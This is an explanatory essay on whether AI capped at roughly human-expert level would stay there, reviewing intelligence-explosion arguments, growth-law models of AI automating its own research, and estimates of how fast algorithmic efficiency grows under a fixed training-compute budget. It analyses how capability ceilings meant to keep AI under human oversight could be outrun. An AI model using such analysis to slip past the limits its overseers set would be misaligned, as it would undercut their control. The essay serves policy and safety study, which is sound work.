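# Whether AI held at human level would stay there

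## What a human-level plateau is and what could push AI past it

A human-level plateau is an extended period in which the best AI systems stay at about the level of human experts. Some AI safety researchers hope for one because they expect people to be able to check and correct systems of that strength, and they would use the time to work out how to make stronger systems safe. But larger training runs are only one of many reasons AI improves, so AI may keep improving even if people stop building larger systems.

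"Human level" refers to a rough range of ability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days, while other AI systems have beaten human experts on a safety research problem. They also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in all areas. AI can therefore stay at human level overall while particular abilities improve.

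### Plateaus that form by themselves and plateaus that people impose

Growth can level off without anyone deciding that it should. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026. A United Nations projection of 2019 has it flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this case as a warning against extending fast growth indefinitely (Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*). The standard equation for such a curve appears in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Write A for the quantity that grows, k for its initial growth rate and K for the level at which it settles:

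dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the second term grows to match the first, and at K growth stops. A population above K shrinks back to it.

A ceiling, by contrast, is a limit that people set deliberately to produce a plateau, such as a cap on the size of training runs. The forces behind growth remain, and only the rule holds them back. If the rule limits only one input to AI progress, capability can keep rising through the others.

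It therefore matters whether a plateau is dynamically stable, meaning that small advances die out instead of adding up or feeding further advances. A stable plateau is like a bowl in which a marble rolls back after a nudge. Drift is like a flat table, where each nudge moves the marble a little and it stays there. Capability keeps growing under a ceiling, but the growth does not speed itself up. Self-sustaining acceleration is like the top of an upturned bowl, where one nudge sends the marble off faster and faster. Better AI produces better AI faster, with no growth in human labour or computing power. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when software alone drives the acceleration and compresses years of progress into months.

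### The terms

"Compute" means computation and the hardware that supplies it. Developers use training compute to make a model. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code where GPT-2 largely babbled. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas before a final training run. For example, a team with a new training method might train small models with and without it, then extrapolate from the difference. Inference compute runs the trained model for its users. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day.

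Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency rose 44-fold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who trained an image recogniser in 2019 with the same training compute as in 2012 had 44 times the effective compute, and one who used ten times as much training compute had 440 times. If training compute were capped, effective compute could still grow through gains in algorithmic efficiency.

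Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run, usually at a small share of that run's cost. OpenAI made ChatGPT by post-training GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation. Elicitation means getting better performance from a finished model through prompts, tools, longer running time or light fine-tuning. The best-known example is telling a language model to "think step by step", which improves its reasoning. Developers also build scaffolds, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow.

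### Routes past a ceiling, and what slows them

AI could become more capable despite a cap on training runs in four ways. Developers could use better algorithms to train a stronger model with the same compute. They could also get more work out of existing models by using them better. Models could learn from their own successful attempts at problems, so the supply of human examples would no longer limit them. Finally, AI systems could work on improving AI, which could speed up progress in the other three ways.

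Several factors work against this. Problems get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so the same rate of progress takes more and more work. Compute is scarce, and without it researchers cannot test their ideas. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the stock of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Some steps take a long time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. When a research project includes tasks that AI cannot do, the whole project has to wait for people to do them.

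Economists use one number, r, the returns to research effort, to describe whether growth in AI labour outpaces the rising difficulty of research problems. Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI will run into computational and physical limits, so AI will reach a natural plateau at some point. It is unclear whether that plateau is anywhere near the level of human experts.

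### From Good to Thorstad

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that machines will not stop at human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. But the argument starts from a machine already well above people, so it does not settle what happens when the best machine is only as good as an expert.

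Another philosopher, David Chalmers, supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010), which split the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are discussed below. For AI to stay at human level, the second premise would have to fail.

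Chalmers defends that premise by considering how people would build human-level AI. If they use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, they can use the same method to go beyond human level. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Copying a human brain in software is not, since a more faithful copy would be no smarter than the original brain. An opponent could reply that humans are at the upper limit of intelligence, that they are at a local peak with no easy path upward, or that they can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Chalmers finds none of these replies very plausible, and it would be odd if evolution had recently reached the maximum.

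Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which favours Chalmers. But they learned much of what they know from human text and demonstrations, which makes the local-peak objection somewhat stronger than it was in 2010. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. They also describe a way around this problem, which developers already use in mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers quickly. They leave open how far that method extends to fields with slower or noisier feedback, such as biology.

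Chalmers's argument that AI would move past human level relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability passes a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. The plateau is then dynamically stable, slightly above where it began. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

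Defeaters are whatever prevents humans or machines from using a capacity to build better systems. Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources, disinclination and active prevention, and thinks failures of motivation are the most likely. A ceiling on AI is a case of active prevention. He grants that governments might try it by legal, financial or military means, but doubts it could succeed indefinitely. When he put the idea to cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not try, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build more advanced AI first.

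Chalmers also stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and Hutter (2012) discusses the same distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. By this standard, a human-level system that runs a thousand times faster is still at human level, even though it does a year of thinking in under nine hours. Running many copies has a similar effect. Chan and colleagues divide OpenAI's ten trillion daily tokens by the roughly half a million that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours, and get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That assumes an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones, which is far from certain. Ord observes that many recent models of an intelligence explosion really describe a "labour explosion" of this sort, with more and cheaper workers of fixed ability. This could still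 happen if each system's capability stayed at human level.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom turned the discussion into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's three speeds for the passage from human level to superintelligence, which are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The speed depends on both optimization power and recalcitrance. Suppose AI does the improving, so that optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps at a modest rate. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate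 of change is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. With the figures Thorstad takes from Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would fall based on the historical record, roughly Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can hold) combined with software advances. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of effort must be adding more capacity than before. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going with enormous increases in labour and capital. He also argues that intelligence did not double along with the hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million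 times in fifty years, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He seems clearly right that the history of chips suggests rising recalcitrance.

Thorstad's wider case against an explosion places the burden of proof on its proponents, since sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary. He adds that good ideas become harder to find: a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit the gain from partial speed-ups, so making nine-tenths of an algorithm instantaneous makes the whole only ten times faster. Physical limits rule out some paths to improvement. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially.

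One candidate now is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled roughly every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. The finding weakens Thorstad's last argument but does not refute it, because task length may not measure intelligence and the inputs were also growing exponentially.

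Thorstad makes a concession, however, that matters more for a human-level plateau. His argument is about superintelligence, meaning systems several orders of magnitude beyond people, and he allows that diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A small advance is enough to end a plateau at the level of human experts, so AI could gradually move past it even if Thorstad is right about everything.

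### Why the question is now practical

For most of this history, human-level AI was hypothetical. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Companies now report that AI does a growing part of their own research. Anthropic puts the share that its systems complete under only high-level human supervision at 26 percent in August 2026. Proposals to limit the process have also become more concrete. Ord mentions enforced pauses at set levels of capability and speed limits on monthly gains, and Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Published plans, including *AI 2040: Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, would have developers stop at about expert level.

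Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, because governments can track chips and set thresholds for training compute. Fast progress in software would soon make those thresholds out of date. Stopping at expert level is also awkward because AI would then match AI researchers, along with other experts.

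## How to tell slow drift from runaway growth

AI systems that match expert researchers add to the workforce that improves AI. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether this workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run growth in technology. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

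### The growth law

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures the returns to more effort at one time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. With λ = 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β, so if β = 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. A company with only human researchers must hire more of them to keep the rate steady.

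Automation changes this because AI then supplies the effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

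The ratio r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r = 2, so doubling cumulative research effort doubles A twice, making it four times as large.

When r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and on paper A reaches infinity at a definite date. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord gives an example of this third case: if dA/dt is proportional to the square root of A, then A grows roughly as the square of time. (He uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but other values of his r mean something different.)

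### Growth that slows without stopping

With r below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero but never gets there, and A keeps rising without limit. The usual descriptions of this case can mislead because they refer to the growth rate, not to A. Chan and colleagues write that progress "fades over time", and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it "fizzling out" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Showing that r is below 1 provides a good argument against an intelligence explosion, but doesn't show that a ceiling would hold.

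Some arithmetic makes the difference clear. Write s for λ − β, and suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace that Chan and colleagues take for recent software progress. The time for A to rise M-fold is then

4.5 months × (1 − M^(−s)) / (1 − 2^(−s))

or 4.5 months for every doubling if s = 0. The times below are calculations from this formula and come from none of the papers. The last row assumes that AI gives no help at all and a human staff of constant size does the work, with β = 1.01.

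| Who does the research | Fourfold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, s = 0.39 (r about 1.4) | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| AI, s = 0 (r = 1) | 9 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| AI, s = −0.3 (r about 0.7) | 10 months | 19 months | 58 months |
| A fixed human staff | 14 months | 41 months | 38 years |

The time needed for a hundredfold gain depends heavily on r, ranging from 16 months if growth speeds up to almost five years if it slows, but r hardly affects the time needed for a fourfold gain. Knowing r is therefore less useful when people want to prevent a smaller margin above human level. If A measures algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold gain is equivalent to ten times the training compute. If that is enough to produce a clearly superhuman system, the cap would last only about 11 to 19 months in the three cases where AI does the research, and about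 three and a half years if AI is kept out of it.

Ord points out, however, that this kind of equation cannot produce a plateau, because it treats diminishing returns the same way at every scale. He calls this a by-product of the simple power law. More flexible equations, such as the one for a population that settles at a fixed level, flatten out easily. So the growth law is poor evidence that AI will never level off, though it does show that ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to make it do so.

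A natural plateau would need some further limit, and Ord lists several candidates. The best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible use of the same compute. Training data might lack the information needed for some skills. Size and complexity might also hamper a system long before it was optimal. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with larger training runs, so capability eventually stops rising if training compute is fixed. There is no particular reason for most of these limits to take effect at the level of human experts. The data limit is the most likely exception, since much of the data comes from humans.

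### How quickly an acceleration would build

Chan and colleagues used the growth law to work out how soon progress could be ten times as fast as today. They averaged estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made for three areas of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate then rises as A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies it by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. A tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, and starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they get

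4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

By the time progress was ten times as fast as at the start, software quality would have risen about 360-fold. Most of the acceleration would come late. After 11 months, software quality would be ten times its starting level, but it would be growing only about two and a half times as fast as at the start. So a ceiling could fail early in an explosion, before anyone was sure that one had begun.

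The 17-month figure rests on several assumptions. Chan and colleagues ignore shortages of compute and data for simplicity, and they count from full automation. The result is proportional to the first doubling time, so doubling that time to nine months would give 34 months. The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

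The ratio r could still be right even if both exponents are too high. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives r without requiring an estimate of either exponent. But the pace of an acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, r would be unchanged and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So an estimate of r is better evidence for whether progress would accelerate than for how soon.

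### When people still do part of the research

The simple model also treats researchers as interchangeable units of labour. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues also call it "potentially questionable" to assume that a more capable system is worth proportionally more researchers, though they think the assumption could just as well understate a brilliant system's contribution.

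Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can improve by becoming more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already perform, or more capable, so that it can perform a larger share of the tasks.

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough for runaway growth on their own. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. When AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about sixfold, given his assumption about how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers, running on the same chips, has to cover more tasks.

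Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here a 1 percent improvement in A raises AI labour per chip by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. σ is between 0 and 1, and is higher if more work on one task can make up for less on another. A lasting acceleration requires both returns to be above 1, so the outcome depends on the smaller one.

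In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over the last of the research tasks. Whether it does depends on how fast the human share shrinks. A ceiling is therefore not safe just because people still do some indispensable work. But the model covers only the substitution of AI labour for human labour, and Tadepalli leaves out possible shortages of compute for training or experiments.

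In the model, too, diminishing returns slow growth without producing a plateau. If the smaller of the two returns is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls but A keeps rising, more slowly than an exponential, so this is drift with or without full automation.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues have a more general way to tell the cases apart, which does not require anyone to know the whole equation. They draw the process as a set of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1 percent change in another causes. In their basic model of AI helping to improve AI, two paths lead from better algorithms to the pace of further improvement:

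- **Direct path:** better algorithms → pace of algorithmic progress
- **AI path:** better algorithms → more capable AI → pace of algorithmic progress

The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of the paths add up to more than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Suppose that 1 percent better algorithms speed up further progress by 0.2 percent directly. They also raise AI capability by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up research by 1.2 percent. The AI path then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the total is 0.8, so growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 1.2 rises to 1.8, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

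The growth law is a special case. Under full automation, the direct path has strength 1 − β and the AI path has strength λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The arrows are useful because their strengths can change over time. For instance, a shortage of human labour or experiment compute would weaken the arrow from AI capability to research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

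In a fuller version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more training compute, more experiments and more AI researchers. A cap on the size of training runs blocks the path through training compute, but companies can still spend the money on experiments and on running AI researchers, both of which lead to better algorithms. In another loop, AI finds more efficient ways to run AI, so the same chips support more AI researchers, who then improve training as well. Because the strengths of the loops add up, several loops that are too weak on their own could together produce an acceleration.

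### Growth spurts and lopsided progress

An acceleration can also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider a system with two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each accounts for half the compute used in training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to that algorithm achieve almost nothing until someone improves the other.

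Spurts can also end because some things have little room for improvement. If a low-level program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts in work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run. They expect smaller boosts in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many more.

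A spurt that ends after one doubling hardly counts as an intelligence explosion, but it matters more for a ceiling at human level because the gain remains. Several spurts in different parts of the system, with quiet periods in between, could carry AI well past human level. An observer could easily mistake one of those quiet periods for a plateau.

Progress may also be uneven across skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that helps improve algorithms from the broad capability that matters for the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into research, so progress in AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in most other work. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all skills, and they expect it to show up in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

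Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each further gain in algorithms raises it. If the loop has a total strength of 1.1, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1 percent improvement in algorithms also reduces the elasticity of broad capability to algorithms by 0.2 percent, Cunningham and colleagues would add −0.2 to the total, which gives 0.9. Broad capability would then keep growing, but at a falling rate, even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

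Ord thinks performance may level off in fields where a computer cannot check answers and reward the right ones, even if AI has unlimited effective compute. A system could then be far beyond people in mathematics but no better than an expert at judging a business plan. Its average across all skills would plateau, but that would not be reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues note that a strong narrow system might discover methods that turn narrow progress into broad progress, such as algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

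### Delay, and what fast progress proves

So far, improvements have fed back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to test an idea, train a new model and put it to work before the model can help with the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay and asks what becomes of a small extra advance. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

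R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the share of that gain that carries through development to the next system, and σ (unrelated to Tadepalli's σ) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small advance grows with each development cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. When these quantities are constant and capability is the logarithm of A, R reduces to λ/β, which equals r.

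The delay does not affect which side of the threshold a system is on, but it limits how fast an advance can grow. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, an extra advance can at most double every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Ord reaches a related conclusion by treating improvement as a series of separate steps. If each step takes some minimum time, growth can become very fast but cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever the exponents. He thinks such a minimum is likely. Designing a better scaffold may take seconds, but better pretraining (a model's main training run) takes months. He therefore thinks it plausible that an acceleration would settle into faster exponential growth and eventually level off, perhaps far above its starting point.

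Burtsev describes a system with R below 1 as stable, but its capability still rises. An extra advance fades only relative to that rising path, just as a marble nudged in a bowl rolls back to the bottom while a lift carries the bowl upward.

In his simulations, he marks one level of capability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence. Every run reaches both, but the time between them depends on how strongly AI feeds back into research. That time is 72 years without any feedback, 53 years with weak feedback and R always below 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries.

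The dates are weak evidence. Burtsev chose four strengths of feedback to show different kinds of behaviour, and he notes that no data yet determine them. The six-month delay is only a plausible guess. He set the starting pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. He also capped capability at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets infinitely hard near the cap, so every acceleration must end, and superintelligence lies below the cap, so every run must reach it. Burtsev acknowledges that a new architecture or theory could raise the cap and start another acceleration. The threshold at R = 1 is more trustworthy than these results, because it does not depend on the cap and Cunningham and colleagues found a closely related condition in a different way.

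Burtsev also considers several developers who learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances. The combined value is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither company is on its own. Someone measuring only inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry.

Fast progress alone is weak evidence of an acceleration. Burtsev notes that a company can speed up by spending more, with no change in R. He also notes that a system that has just crossed the threshold looks much like one making ordinary progress. Ord adds that returns over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will explode. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but not necessarily heading for infinity.

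The same progress can also look steady or accelerating depending on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. The time horizons that METR publishes resemble the average time a machine runs before it fails, which goes to infinity when the machine stops making mistakes. A system could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack abilities that the tasks do not test.

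Evaluators can check whether a ceiling is holding by giving the best systems the same broad set of tasks every few months. Any lasting rise in scores shows that capability is drifting, whatever the value of r. Estimating how long the ceiling will last is harder and requires information from inside the companies. Burtsev would check whether each gain in AI's research ability does more than the last to produce the next one. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially in pretraining and in the later training that uses verifiable rewards.

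## How much a fixed training budget gains from better algorithms

Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers could still get more out of each run by improving their algorithms. How fast capability would rise depends on how much better a run of the same size becomes each year. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate how much of the growth in capability comes from larger training runs and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain.

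### Measuring what compute does not explain

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. It does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and compute cannot explain the difference. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes how to measure the gain in his essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). MMLU scores rose with training compute among OpenAI's other GPT models, and that trend can be used to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. This implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000 over five years.

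Comparing a single pair of models can be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, efficiency would be rising 244-million-fold a year. Estimates also depend on the performance standard chosen. OpenAI's 44-fold gain in image recognition is the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier standard would have made algorithms look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A harder standard would have attributed almost all the progress to algorithms, because early models might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

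Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used many models at once. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

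C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models trained in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so that only compute varied. Meta's three LLaMA families gave an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. (GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4.) They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each leading model's capability and found that b had grown by 0.297 units a year. To get a year's improvement with the old algorithms, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute.

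This sixfold figure is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The growth in b measures how much capability rises at fixed compute, which is the main thing that matters for judging a cap. It varies much less, from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year across the three families, or from about 0.1 to 0.5 with statistical error included. The best models overall gained 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms account for slightly more than half of that.

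Ho and colleagues also tried a cruder check that does not need k, comparing models with about the same training compute. Capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, but the results for individual compute levels ranged from 0.1 to 1.6, so this is only loose support.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate is an older one from 2024, when Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu and others fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Their data cover only pretraining and end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any one time. Parker Whitfill has since argued that this assumption could bias the result, partly because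 models trained with more compute also tend to use it more efficiently. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

Two other figures are close to the 2024 one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the falling prices of openly available models. These figures only weakly support the 2024 one, because Amodei was guessing and prices reflect training efficiency only indirectly.

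Anson Ho's best guess is now a gain of about 10 times a year across the whole training process, including post-training. He judged this from the published estimates, because developers reveal too little about their post-training compute to fit a trend. One reason to go above the older figures is that early reasoning models alone were worth roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. These models also cost more to run, however, so part of that gain came from inference compute.

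The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line to the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date.

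| Estimate | What it counts | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | Remainder after subtracting compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | Judgement from published estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up, with post-training, 2023–2025 | Line through the most efficient models | 16× to 60× | Not comparable |

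The MIRI figures are high mainly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer can reproduce an existing capability by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually count only the compute for the small model, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But as Anson Ho notes, this kind of distillation does not make the largest runs stronger. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not let a 10^25 run go beyond them. The MIRI figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly other developers would reach a ceiling than of how quickly the leaders would rise above it.

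All these estimates also depend on benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests without improving them as much at real work, which makes progress look faster than it is.

### How much of the gain comes from data

The remainder includes better data as well as better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho does not think their designs differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

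Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, claims that most algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers trained early language models on raw web pages, but they train recent ones on carefully filtered text. Much of this text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it, and developers choose it to suit the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025.

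The claim is plausible, but the spending shows only that developers think data is valuable, not how much efficiency it adds. Anson Ho points out that some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. He thinks data probably explains a large part of the gain but is not convinced that the numbers add up.

If Millidge is right, a cap on training compute is a weaker restraint, because developers could keep improving the data for runs of the same size. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text helps only once, while the supply of post-training data is easier to expand. AI systems could also help produce post-training data, unless data runs short.

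### Gains that depend on larger training runs

The main objection to these estimates is that much of the measured gain may exist only because training runs kept growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the gain from experiments. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If many separate inventions produced this gain, removing them one at a time from a modern model (an ablation) should show how much each contributed.

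The experiments used a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each one replaced a single component with an alternative, often an older one, retrained the model and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same error in predicting text. A newer way of encoding each word's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67. Changes to the training schedule made less than 5 percent difference, and no single component cut compute by as much as a factor of two.

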